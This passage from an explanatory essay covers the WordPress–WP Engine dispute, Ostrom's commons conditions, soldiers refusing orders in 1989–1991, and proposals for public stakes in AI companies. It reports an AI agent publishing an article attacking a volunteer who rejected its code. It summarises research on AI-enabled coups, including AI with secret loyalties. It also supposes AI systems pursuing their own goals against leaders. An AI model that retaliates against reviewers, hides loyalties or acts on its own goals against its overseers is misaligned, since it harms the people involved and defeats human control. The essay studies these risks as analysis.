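WordPress had no elected committee to appeal to. Matt Mullenweg, who created it with Mike Little in 2003, runs Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. He also personally owns WordPress.org, the site that supplies updates and plugins (add-ons such as sign-up forms). A charity, the WordPress Foundation, owns the trademarks, but Automattic kept a licence to use them commercially. WP Engine competes with Automattic in hosting and makes popular plugins. WP Engine's chief executive swore that until shortly before the lawsuit she had thought WordPress.org belonged to the charity, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). The order is the best account of the dispute's first months, though it rests on sworn statements that nobody has yet tested at trial.

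In September 2024, Mullenweg accused WP Engine of building a half-billion-dollar business on WordPress while contributing 40 hours of work a week to it. Automattic demanded 8 per cent of WP Engine's revenue, either as a royalty or as staff time that WordPress.org would direct. The grievance was reasonable, since hosting companies profit from code that other people wrote and the licence does not oblige them to give anything back. WP Engine refused to pay and replied that it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in its WordPress business and that most people used its plugins for free.

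On 25 September, Mullenweg blocked sites on WP Engine's servers from getting updates and plugins through WordPress.org. He lifted the block two days later and reimposed it on 1 October. From 8 October, anyone logging in to WordPress.org had to tick a box declaring that they had no connection with WP Engine. On 12 October, WordPress.org took over ACF, a WP Engine plugin with more than two million installations, renamed it and listed itself as the author. Websites with automatic updates turned on switched to the new version. Mullenweg said WP Engine's fix for a security flaw had been incomplete.

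TechRadar's *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access* reports that cancellation requests from WP Engine's customers rose by 14 per cent in late September and 17 per cent in early October. Mullenweg told a journalist that the next deal might be a takeover of WP Engine, because "they have no leverage".

WP Engine sued, and in December 2024 the court ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore its access, remove the tick box and return the plugin (WP Tavern, *Court grants WP Engine preliminary injunction against Automattic*). In September 2025 the judge let the defamation and trade libel claims proceed but dismissed the antitrust claims (Courthouse News, *WPEngine dodges most of dismissal bid in WordPress licensing fight*, 2025). She also rejected the attempted extortion claim, because WP Engine could cite no binding authority that California law allows such a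 suit (PPC Land, *WordPress founders beat major lawsuit claims in federal court ruling*). Automattic countersued over the trademarks that October. WP Engine then alleged that internal documents listed at least ten other companies that Automattic could approach for similar fees (Webhosting.today, *WP Engine claims Automattic planned royalty fees*, 2026).

In the latest ruling, on 24 September 2026, the judge revived WP Engine's antitrust claims. If WP Engine wins on those, it could collect three times its damages, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*. Montti (2026) also counts seven wins for Automattic in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*. WP Engine has separately asked the court to throw out Automattic's trademark claims because messages it wanted from Mullenweg's devices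 are missing. At a hearing on 7 October, the judge said he was leaning towards refusing.

Like WP Engine, Automattic's own board failed to restrain Mullenweg. On 9 September 2026 it voted to put him on leave. He was back in charge 33 hours later, and the three directors who had opposed him were gone. Mullenweg says he controls 84 per cent of the company's votes (Dina, 2026, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*).

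### Why copying the code was a weak remedy

WP Engine was free to copy every line of WordPress. Automattic's lawyers argued that it could have copied WordPress.org too, and by 30 September 2024 it had partly done so. WP Engine's *Ensuring Stability and Security* says that customers could then update their sites in the usual way. But its technology chief described serious weaknesses to the court:

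- The standard WordPress code contains WordPress.org's address, and website owners have no setting to change it. A copy elsewhere does nothing for a site that still looks for updates at the old address.
- WordPress.org limits how fast outsiders can download from it, so bringing the copy up to date could take days.
- WordPress.org does not announce when a plugin has changed, so the copy could miss an urgent security fix.
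- The copy had the plugins' code but not their ratings, reviews or installation counts, which people use to decide what is safe to install.
- Mullenweg could break the copying process at any time by making small changes to his site.

WP Engine's copy also did little for people who used its plugins on other companies' servers, many of whom would not have known that an update existed. A full rival to WordPress could not have used the WordPress name. The right to copy was valuable because it kept WP Engine's customers online, but it covered only the software, which was already plentiful.

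Forks work better when contributors leave along with the code. In February 2002, most contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia feared that it would carry advertising, so they moved their work to a server at the University of Seville. Wikipedia has never carried advertising, probably in part because of the walkout. In 2010, many of the programmers behind the office software OpenOffice left Oracle, the company that controlled it, and founded LibreOffice. The main Linux distributors switched to LibreOffice, and Oracle gave up OpenOffice within a year.

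Leaving a software project is still harder than leaving a !Kung camp. People who leave can take the code, but they have to win over the users, reviewers and distributors again. In June 2025 some WordPress developers, with the Linux Foundation's support, launched FAIR, a system that lets websites get plugins from many independent servers. It addresses the dependence on a central server that makes leaving hard, but it can protect only the websites that adopt it. The same problem could arise with machines. A free design for a household robot would not make the robot's owner independent if the robot accepted repairs and updates only from its maker's server.

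### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. These conditions help explain why Wikipedia's disputes usually stay inside Wikipedia while WordPress's ended up in federal court.

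| Ostrom's condition | Wikipedia | WordPress.org in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Anyone may read, and published rules say who may not edit | Open to all until the owner excluded one company |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match burdens to benefits | Each language edition writes most of its own | Companies gave what they chose |
| Users can change the rules | Editors can | The owner decided |
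| Monitors answer to users | Every edit is public, and editors can recall administrators | The owner answered to nobody |
| Penalties start small | Warnings, then short blocks, then bans | A complete block within a week of the payment demand |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Discussion pages and an elected committee | Lawyers |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Usually, though the Foundation can intervene | Users had no governing body to respect |
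| Layers of self-government in large systems | Topic groups, language editions, Foundation | One man ran the site and the company and was a director of the charity |

Mullenweg's grievance was about the second condition. WordPress had a voluntary scheme in which companies pledged hours of work, but no jointly agreed rule, so he tried to impose one. An agreed rule might have prevented the dispute. Ostrom's villages were small and their pastures could be overgrazed, whereas copying a program does not wear it out. Her conditions still fit these projects because their reviewers and servers can be overloaded. Two cases are too few to show which of the eight conditions matters most, but the third probably had the largest effect here. If WordPress's users had been able to outvote the owner of the update server, he would have needed to persuade them before cutting anyone off.

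### Reputation as a reward and a rank

Many contributors work partly for recognition. The economist Jana Gallus tested this on the German-language Wikipedia by giving a purely symbolic award to randomly selected new editors. They were about 20 per cent more likely to still be active the next month than similar newcomers who received no award. This is good evidence that praise matters, though many recipients still left. For programmers, a good reputation can also lead to a well-paid job, but that incentive would disappear in an economy without wages.

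A ranking by reputation is gentler than one by wealth, because nobody can inherit a record of good edits. But people who arrive early have more time to build that record, and Shaw and Hill note that in nearly every project of this kind a small group makes a very large share of the contributions. Reputation is also hard to move to another site. The plugin ACF had 4.5 stars from more than 1,200 reviews, all on WordPress.org. When WordPress.org took over the plugin's page, its replacement, which was less than a day old, displayed nearly twelve years of reviews that other people's work had earned.

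### What AI did to the reviewers

AI has made contributions much easier to produce, and the people who check them have struggled to keep up. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for moving data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were AI-written nonsense, and that only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Volunteers had to read each one anyway. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A few months later, better AI had improved the reports. Stenberg said most of the nonsense had gone, but so many good reports were arriving that they took up hours of his day.

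Wikipedia's editors changed their rules for the same reason. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an AI-written article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that no human checked it, such as invented references. Volunteers can also be attacked for rejecting work. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the graph-drawing software matplotlib, rejected a change from an AI agent, which then published an article attacking him by name.

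An obvious defence is to accept work only from people the reviewers already know. This saves time but makes it harder for newcomers to earn a reputation, and it strengthens the insiders whom Michels worried about. Projects could instead let AI do more of the reviewing. Volunteers would welcome the help but lose leverage. Twenty administrators would have found it much harder to sway the Wikimedia Foundation in 2019 if software could have taken over their work immediately.

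### People who can afford to leave

Wikipedia's editors live on wages, pensions or their families' money, and companies pay many free-software programmers. An editor whom Wikipedia bans for life loses a hobby and some friends but no income, so its administrators' power is far milder than that of the Kuwaiti officials who could stop a widow's allowance. WP Engine was more vulnerable because its whole business ran on WordPress, and it needed a court order to get its access back.

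These projects meet the first of the four conditions, material plenty, only for information. They partly meet the second. If every volunteer stopped, existing copies would keep working, but articles would go out of date and security flaws would go unfixed. They do not meet the third. An administrator can block an account but cannot arrest anyone, and even Mullenweg had to obey a judge, who relies on people to enforce her orders. As for the fourth, Wikipedia and WordPress have hundreds of millions of users, but only thousands of people help run them.

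## When soldiers refuse orders, and what automated force would change

A government needs thousands of people to clear a crowd from a city square, and they may refuse. In Leipzig in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, communist leaders prepared to use force against crowds but held back, partly because of doubts among the people who would have had to use it. In Beijing in June 1989, some officers had the same doubts, but the army fired on the crowds anyway.

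### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

By the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig were marching for reform every Monday after prayers for peace. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered regional party chiefs to stop any further "riots" before they began. The historian Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* describes the plan for 9 October. About 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and factory militiamen were to prevent a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they were to split it up, surround the parts and arrest the leaders. Another 5,000 party members and officials were to argue with the crowd.

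According to Schneider's *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (1990), officers told the riot police that morning that a peaceful outcome was unlikely. Hospitals set up emergency beds and had thousands of extra units of blood ready. Schneider could not establish whether anyone had given a specific order to shoot.

Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 began marching shortly before 6:30 p.m. At 6:35 the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party chief, then told the forces to do nothing unless attacked. Hackenberg had phoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

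Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives a slightly different account, in which Hackenberg could not reach Honecker and cancelled the order on his own authority. Hertle's version is more detailed, but in both, the decision to retreat started with officials in Leipzig.

Hertle thinks the crowd was so large that the commanders lost the will to act. The marchers also stayed peaceful, which gave the commanders no excuse to act. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur had warned three local party officials that shooting could start a civil war, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, and together they issued an appeal for calm. Schneider believes the appeal helped but the size of the crowd mattered more.

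Many of the militiamen did not turn up, though neither Hertle nor Schneider describes a unit refusing a direct order to fire. Only one battalion arrived at full strength, and five other units had between 40 and 58 per cent of their men. The rest had stayed at home or changed sides. The militiamen were part-time fighters from the city's factories, so many probably had workmates in the crowd. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month.

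### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency while holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Yazov wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed the next day, that he thought would break up the Soviet Union. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, and large crowds gathered to protect it.

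The army obeyed at first, and tanks entered Moscow as ordered. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, finds no evidence that any general objected when Yazov explained the plan to the high command. On 20 August several generals and KGB officers met to plan an assault on the White House, and none refused to take part. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he thought the assault a "dubious idea" but kept this to himself. Meanwhile he and the head of the air force were privately promising Yeltsin that they would disobey an order to attack. That night Yazov heard how large the crowds were and told the troops to halt. He withdrew them from the city the next day.

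The KGB's elite Alpha unit had told its commander it would not storm the building. Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021) traces this refusal to an attack on the television tower in Vilnius that January, in which 14 Lithuanians and one member of the unit died. The KGB concealed the unit's role, and no high-ranking official went to the dead man's funeral. The survivors felt their superiors had disowned them.

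Army officers had similar reasons for distrust. The journalist Alexander Golts recalls in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that Soviet leaders had blamed a general for the deaths of demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989, although he had been following their orders. In 1991 the plotters would not put their orders in writing, so officers suspected that they would again take the blame. Golts thinks Grachev mainly wanted to be on the winning side and did not act out of democratic conviction.

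According to Grachev, he and his deputies refused outright to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August. This is hard to reconcile with his presence at the next day's planning meeting, and he had a reason to embellish, since he later became Yeltsin's defence minister. Because only a few troops changed sides, *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* concludes that the crowds stopped the assault. But a crowd can stop tanks only if the people in charge of them are reluctant to kill large numbers of civilians. The same paper says commanders were willing to deploy their forces but "balked" at using them.

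### Beijing, June 1989

Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, decided on 17 May 1989 to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. The next day, Major General Xu Qinxian came from hospital, where he was being treated for kidney stones, and received orders to bring 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city.

Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) partially translates his court martial, video of which appeared online in late 2025. Xu told his superiors that the protests needed a political solution. He said that the lines are clear in a battle, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and anyone who carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". He suggested that China's legislature could discuss the order. When his superiors pressed him, he answered that they could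 appoint him and could also dismiss him.

But Xu did not try to stop his troops. He passed the order on by telephone and said only that he would not take part himself. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops the following day, but the leadership had already decided to replace him. His army went to Beijing without him. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports that he later spent four years in prison.

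On 20 May, ordinary people in Beijing stopped the troops' first attempt to enter the city. One soldier, then 17, told Jacobs and Buckley that crowds surrounded his convoy for three days. They brought the soldiers food, took them to the toilet and argued with them the whole time. Commanders worried that the troops might waver and pulled them out.

The leadership mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 soldiers from across the country. In camps outside the city, officers taught them that a small minority was trying to overthrow the Communist Party. On 3 June the troops received orders to take the square "at any cost". Estimates of how many civilians they killed range from hundreds to more than a thousand.

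Some commanders still held back. Xu Feng, who led a division, kept his men in the suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. But with so many other units on the move, the army did not need his. Rumours of mutiny did not help the protesters either. A soldier in Xu Feng's division took extra ammunition because he feared he would have to fight Xu Qinxian's old army.

Torigian suggests that the order held, even though so many senior people disliked it, because of Deng's standing as a revolutionary leader and party discipline. Even Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, who refused to enforce martial law, accepted that Deng had the right to declare it. Officers believed that open resistance would bring worse punishment and help the party's enemies.

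The doubts in the three cities were similar, but Deng was more determined than Yazov or the officials in Leipzig, and he could replace people who hesitated. China's present leader, Xi Jinping, seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Torigian quotes him as saying that the party survived in 1989 because the army stayed loyal, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because its party lost control of the army. In August 2026 Xi publicly praised the decision to crush the protests (Zhuang 2026, *Xi says China needs 'indomitable fighting spirit,' praises Tiananmen crackdown*).

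### How often refusal matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected, and large campaigns were more likely to cause defections. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that a large and varied crowd probably includes some of the soldiers' friends and relatives, and that soldiers who are not under attack have less reason to shoot.

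One problem is that soldiers also defect because they expect the government to lose, as Grachev did. If many officers are like him, some defections are a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause. The data also omit protests that the police crushed on the first day, because campaigns were included only once they had attracted a substantial following. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, found that many campaigns counted as nonviolent had included riots.

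Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth (2020) reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded. So the evidence supports the fairly modest claim that governments are in danger when many of their enforcers refuse orders at once, and that peaceful crowds make such refusal more likely.

East Germany, the Soviet Union and China all had populations of millions but met none of the other three conditions for a close precedent. Goods were often short, workers could stop production by striking, and the leaders needed soldiers and police to obey them. These cases are useful as evidence because they show how much could depend on that obedience.

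### Why elites would share power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that rich elites give poor people the vote when they fear a revolution and have no other way to make a believable promise.

A simplified version of their model needs three numbers. Elites receive a share θ of national income, and the poor get the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt destroys a share μ of income. It succeeds with probability q, in which case the poor take everything that is left, and if it fails they get nothing. On average, a revolt pays when

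q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

Suppose elites have 60 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent. The poor already have 40 per cent and could win 70, so to expect a gain from revolting they need a chance of success above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If automation raises the elites' share to 95 per cent, the poor have only 5 per cent to lose, and the threshold drops to 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07.

Automation would therefore give people a much stronger motive to revolt. But if it also let a government replace its soldiers, it would lower their chance of winning. The left side of the formula, q(1 − μ), is the smallest share of income that will keep the poor from revolting, and it does not depend on how unequal the society is to begin with:

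| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Smallest share that prevents one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 5% | 3.5% |

In the last row, elites with 95 per cent of income could take even more and still be safe.

This explains why elites might give the poor money, but not why they would give them the vote. Goldstein and Salib, who discuss the model, stress that the danger of revolution comes and goes, so the poor expect elites to take back any concession once the danger has passed.

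Suppose national income is 100 a year for ten years, and elites usually keep 60. A lost war then briefly raises the chance of a successful revolt to 80 per cent. Revolting now would bring the poor an average of 56 a year, or 560 over the decade. Elites could offer them all of this year's income, but would go back to paying them 40 a year afterwards, for a total of only 460. If the poor instead get the vote and use it to raise their share to 60 a year, they receive 600 and have no reason to revolt. Elites then keep 40 a year, compared with an average of 14 if the poor had revolted.

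Votes solve the problem only if they are hard to take away. Goldstein and Salib think they usually are, because ending them requires broad consent or a coup. However, Kuwait's emir ended them by decree.

The historical evidence partly supports Acemoglu and Robinson. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. But politicians also extend it to gain supporters against their rivals, as a Kuwaiti prince did with the Bedouins. The model treats the poor as a single person. In reality, each poor person would prefer to let others take the risk, and q depends heavily on what the soldiers do.

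### What AI could take away

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this dependence on soldiers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that even dictators now need soldiers and officials. An AI system that was better than the best human experts at things like strategy and weapons development could do much of the work these people do. A small group that controlled it might then seize power without winning over anyone else, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this.

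Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three dangers. AI workers could be loyal only to the head of an institution. They could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

The first danger would have changed all three events. An automated force would have had no workmates among the marchers in Leipzig to keep it at home. In Moscow, it would not have resented officials for missing a funeral or wondered who would take the blame. In Beijing, nobody could have won it over with food and three days of argument, and Deng would not have needed to bring in troops from across the country.

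Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that AI could stop a crowd from forming. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduced later unrest. This is evidence that surveillance can help a government, though it comes from a state that already had a large and obedient police force. Carvalho describes the worst outcome, in which elites no longer need the public and abandon it, as unlikely but catastrophic.

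Automated force might sometimes kill fewer people. A man who rode with the troops in Beijing told Jacobs and Buckley that the soldiers were shaking with fear and rage when they began shooting into the crowd. The paramilitary police complained in an assessment that they had too few shields and non-lethal weapons. Machines that felt no fear might have cleared the square with much less bloodshed. But the protesters would still have lost, and a government that could clear squares without killing anyone would probably do it more often.

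### Reasons to doubt that rulers would be safe

Goldstein and Salib reply that the same technology could make rulers more vulnerable. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that new inventions may put very destructive weapons within ordinary people's reach. Leaders would then have more to fear from their citizens.

This would be an unpleasant form of protection. Poisoned arrows made !Kung bullies cautious, but they also made quarrels deadly. A modern government would also have a strong excuse to watch everyone. Destructive weapons would make revolt less worthwhile. If a revolt destroyed 90 per cent of income instead of 30, the threshold in the example with a 95 per cent elite share would rise from 0.07 to 0.5.

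Cheap AI would be a more attractive safeguard than cheap weapons. Carvalho thinks that if small organisations and individuals could run advanced AI on their own computers, the leading companies could no longer coerce people by cutting them off. Citizens could also use it to organise or find out what officials were doing. However, Carvalho expects that elites would still lose their need for workers, so cheap AI would address only part of the problem. A government might also have far more computers and robots than its opponents, even if everyone used the same software.

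AI systems might not obey, either. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems may have their own goals and come into conflict with leaders, as human subjects do. If they owned very little, they might even favour taxing the rich. A ruler could not rely on such a force, but AI systems that disobeyed for their own reasons would not necessarily help the public, and might be as hard for a parliament to control as for a dictator.

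Courts, legislatures, regional governments and competing companies would also still exist, at least at first, and together they could stop one group from taking control of everything. This is probably the best reply for the near future, when people will still do much of the work of government. Its weakness is that courts, like the one in the WordPress dispute, rely on other people to enforce their orders.

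### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Another proposal is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Law-Following AI* and warn against "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever controls them. Such a system would restore some of the resistance that human officials now provide, possibly more reliably, since it would have no career or family to worry about.

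Law-following AI may offer less protection when the law is unclear or the ruler controls it. Xu Qinxian's superiors had an order from the military leadership, but he thought the legislature could have a say because the constitution had made the army part of the state. An AI commander would have had to decide within hours who was right. In Kuwait, officials who took away people's citizenship were mostly applying decrees, so a system that obeyed the decrees would have helped the officials. Law-following AI therefore offers the most protection where independent courts can tell it what the law is.

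Dividing command would also help, because if the police, the army and the courts each controlled separate systems, a ruler would need all of them to cooperate. The planned assault in Moscow needed the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, and doubts in any of them could have stopped it. But the division would offer little protection if every agency's system came from the same supplier and had the same hidden loyalty. Divided command can also slow the response to an attack, which gives governments a reason to weaken the division in an emergency.

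Somebody also has to impose these safeguards while people still have the leverage to insist on them, because a leader who already commanded an automated army would have little reason to accept an audit. Some writers would go further and give citizens the power to switch off machines, usually as part of a plan for public ownership.

### The law on autonomous weapons and policing

No treaty in force specifically bans autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on them, and the UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty. But the main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where countries decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

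That convention covers armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A new agreement under it could restrict autonomous weapons on a battlefield and still not apply to a march like the one in Leipzig. Human rights law does apply to policing and permits lethal force only when necessary to protect life, whether an officer or a machine uses it.

National rules leave similar gaps. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It does restrict the police, who since February 2025 have been allowed to use live facial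 recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

Voters can still influence such rules. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies. After protests, it reversed the decision a week later.

Under the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), governments should not punish police officers who refuse an unlawful order to use force, and officers who knowingly obey an obviously unlawful order cannot escape responsibility by blaming a superior. The principles are not binding, and they assume that a ruler needs human officers to carry out such orders.

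## Proposals to give the public a share of automated production

If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, people could no longer protect themselves by going on strike or refusing orders. Owning some of the machines might give them an income and some control over what the machines do. In June 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump both spoke in favour of giving Americans a stake in AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had been suggesting this for months. They disagreed about how large the stake should be and whether it should come with votes.

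### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill, as published by his office, would create a public fund that owned half of every large AI company in the United States. For example, a company with one million shares would have to issue another million and give them to the fund. The company would lose no money or equipment, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it as before. If the founders held a special class of shares with extra votes, the fund would get half of that class too.

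Sanders describes this as a one-time tax of 50 per cent, but the bill also covers shares that a company issues later. For every share the company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give another to the fund. Without this rule, new shares would gradually reduce the public's stake below half.

The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. A company such as Amazon, which also sells groceries, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would own half of only the AI business.

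Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, could not own shares in AI companies, and would have to publish their votes at least every three months. They would also choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

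With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Some shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win. A founder who has 84 per cent of the votes, as Matt Mullenweg says he does at Automattic, would be left with 42 per cent and could no longer replace the board alone.

### What the fund could pay

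The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year on cash payments or services such as health care and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending every time, so the payments would be no more automatic than Alaska's dividend.

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The table compares this with a smaller stake and a fund large enough to replace a modest salary.

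| Fund | Value | 5% payout per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| 5% of the same companies | $0.7 trillion | $102 |
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $0.05 trillion | $7 |
| A fund that could replace a salary | $274 trillion | $40,000 |

The Federal Reserve put the net worth of all American households, including their homes and pensions, at about $180 trillion in late 2025. A fund that paid everyone $40,000 would have to be worth about one and a half times that. Sanders's fund would reach that size in about 22 years if AI companies grew by 18 per cent a year, as the automated economy does in Korinek and Suh's simulations. At 7 per cent a year, it would take 54 years.

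The fund would change who owns wealth much more than it would change most people's incomes. An equal share of its $7 trillion would be about $20,500 a person. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the combined wealth of the eight richest Americans at more than $2.9 trillion, which is more than the poorest 59 per cent of households own together. The fund would be worth over twice those households' combined wealth, but none of them could sell their share of it.

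Even the $1,020 is doubtful. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, though the bill itself provides only that no payout may require a sale. Either way, the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. If they paid 1 per cent of their market value in dividends, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person. The commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on data centres.

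A fund has good reason not to sell its shares, because it would lose the votes that come with them. A fund that sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year would lose half its shares and votes in about fourteen years. But if it keeps its shares to keep control, people may have to wait a long time to receive much money.

If AI companies lost value, the fund would bear half of the loss. If share prices halved, so would the $1,020. Sanders's office argues that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", and it is true that taxpayers would lose no money they had put in. Sanders's bill would average the fund's value over only one year, compared with five in Alaska. The fund would also hold only AI companies, while Alaska's and Norway's funds spread their money across many industries.

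### Investment, presidents and conflicts of interest

Opponents expect the tax to discourage investment. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the $200 million threshold would probably apply to many companies besides the industry leaders. Because a company would owe nothing with AI sales of $199 million but half its shares with sales of $201 million, some founders would try to keep sales just below the threshold.

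The rule giving the fund half of any later share issue may do more harm. To raise $10 billion from investors, a company would have to issue $20 billion worth of shares. It could borrow or reinvest its profits instead, but OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors to pay for computers and energy (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and still attracts investment, but it lets them deduct most investment costs straight away, so the state bears much of the cost. Sanders's bill would take half of the ownership without paying half of the costs. Oil fields also can't move abroad, whereas analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that AI companies would. The bill would still treat a company as American after it moved if its old shareholders kept most of it, but it would be much harder to collect shares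 from a new rival that engineers had started in another country. Nobody has tried such a tax on a fast-growing industry, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Companies may also challenge the law in court as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes.

The commission's independence is another weak point. If one party held the presidency and both houses, its leaders would write the lists, its president would choose from them and its senators would confirm the choices. No more than four commissioners could come from one party, but the governing party could still fill the other seats with sympathetic independents. The president would have 30 days to nominate someone from each list, but the bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

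Commissioners would also have some protection from dismissal, because the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Courts might not enforce this limit. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies with similar protections while their lawsuits continued. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes at every company able to build the loyal AI systems that Davidson and colleagues fear.

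The bill might also make the government less willing to regulate AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government that owned AI shares would want to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it was unsuitable. Zuckerman suspects this is why AI companies like the idea of a fund.

This objection is reasonable but easy to overstate, because the government already taxes these companies' profits at 21 per cent, which gives it a financial interest a little like owning a fifth of their shares without any votes. A public stake would increase that interest and make it more visible, since voters whose annual payment depended on AI share prices might punish politicians who lowered them. Owning half the shares would at least give the government enough votes to restrain the companies, while a 5 per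 cent stake would create a smaller conflict of interest but give it almost no power to act on the public's behalf.

### OpenAI's fund and Trump's talks

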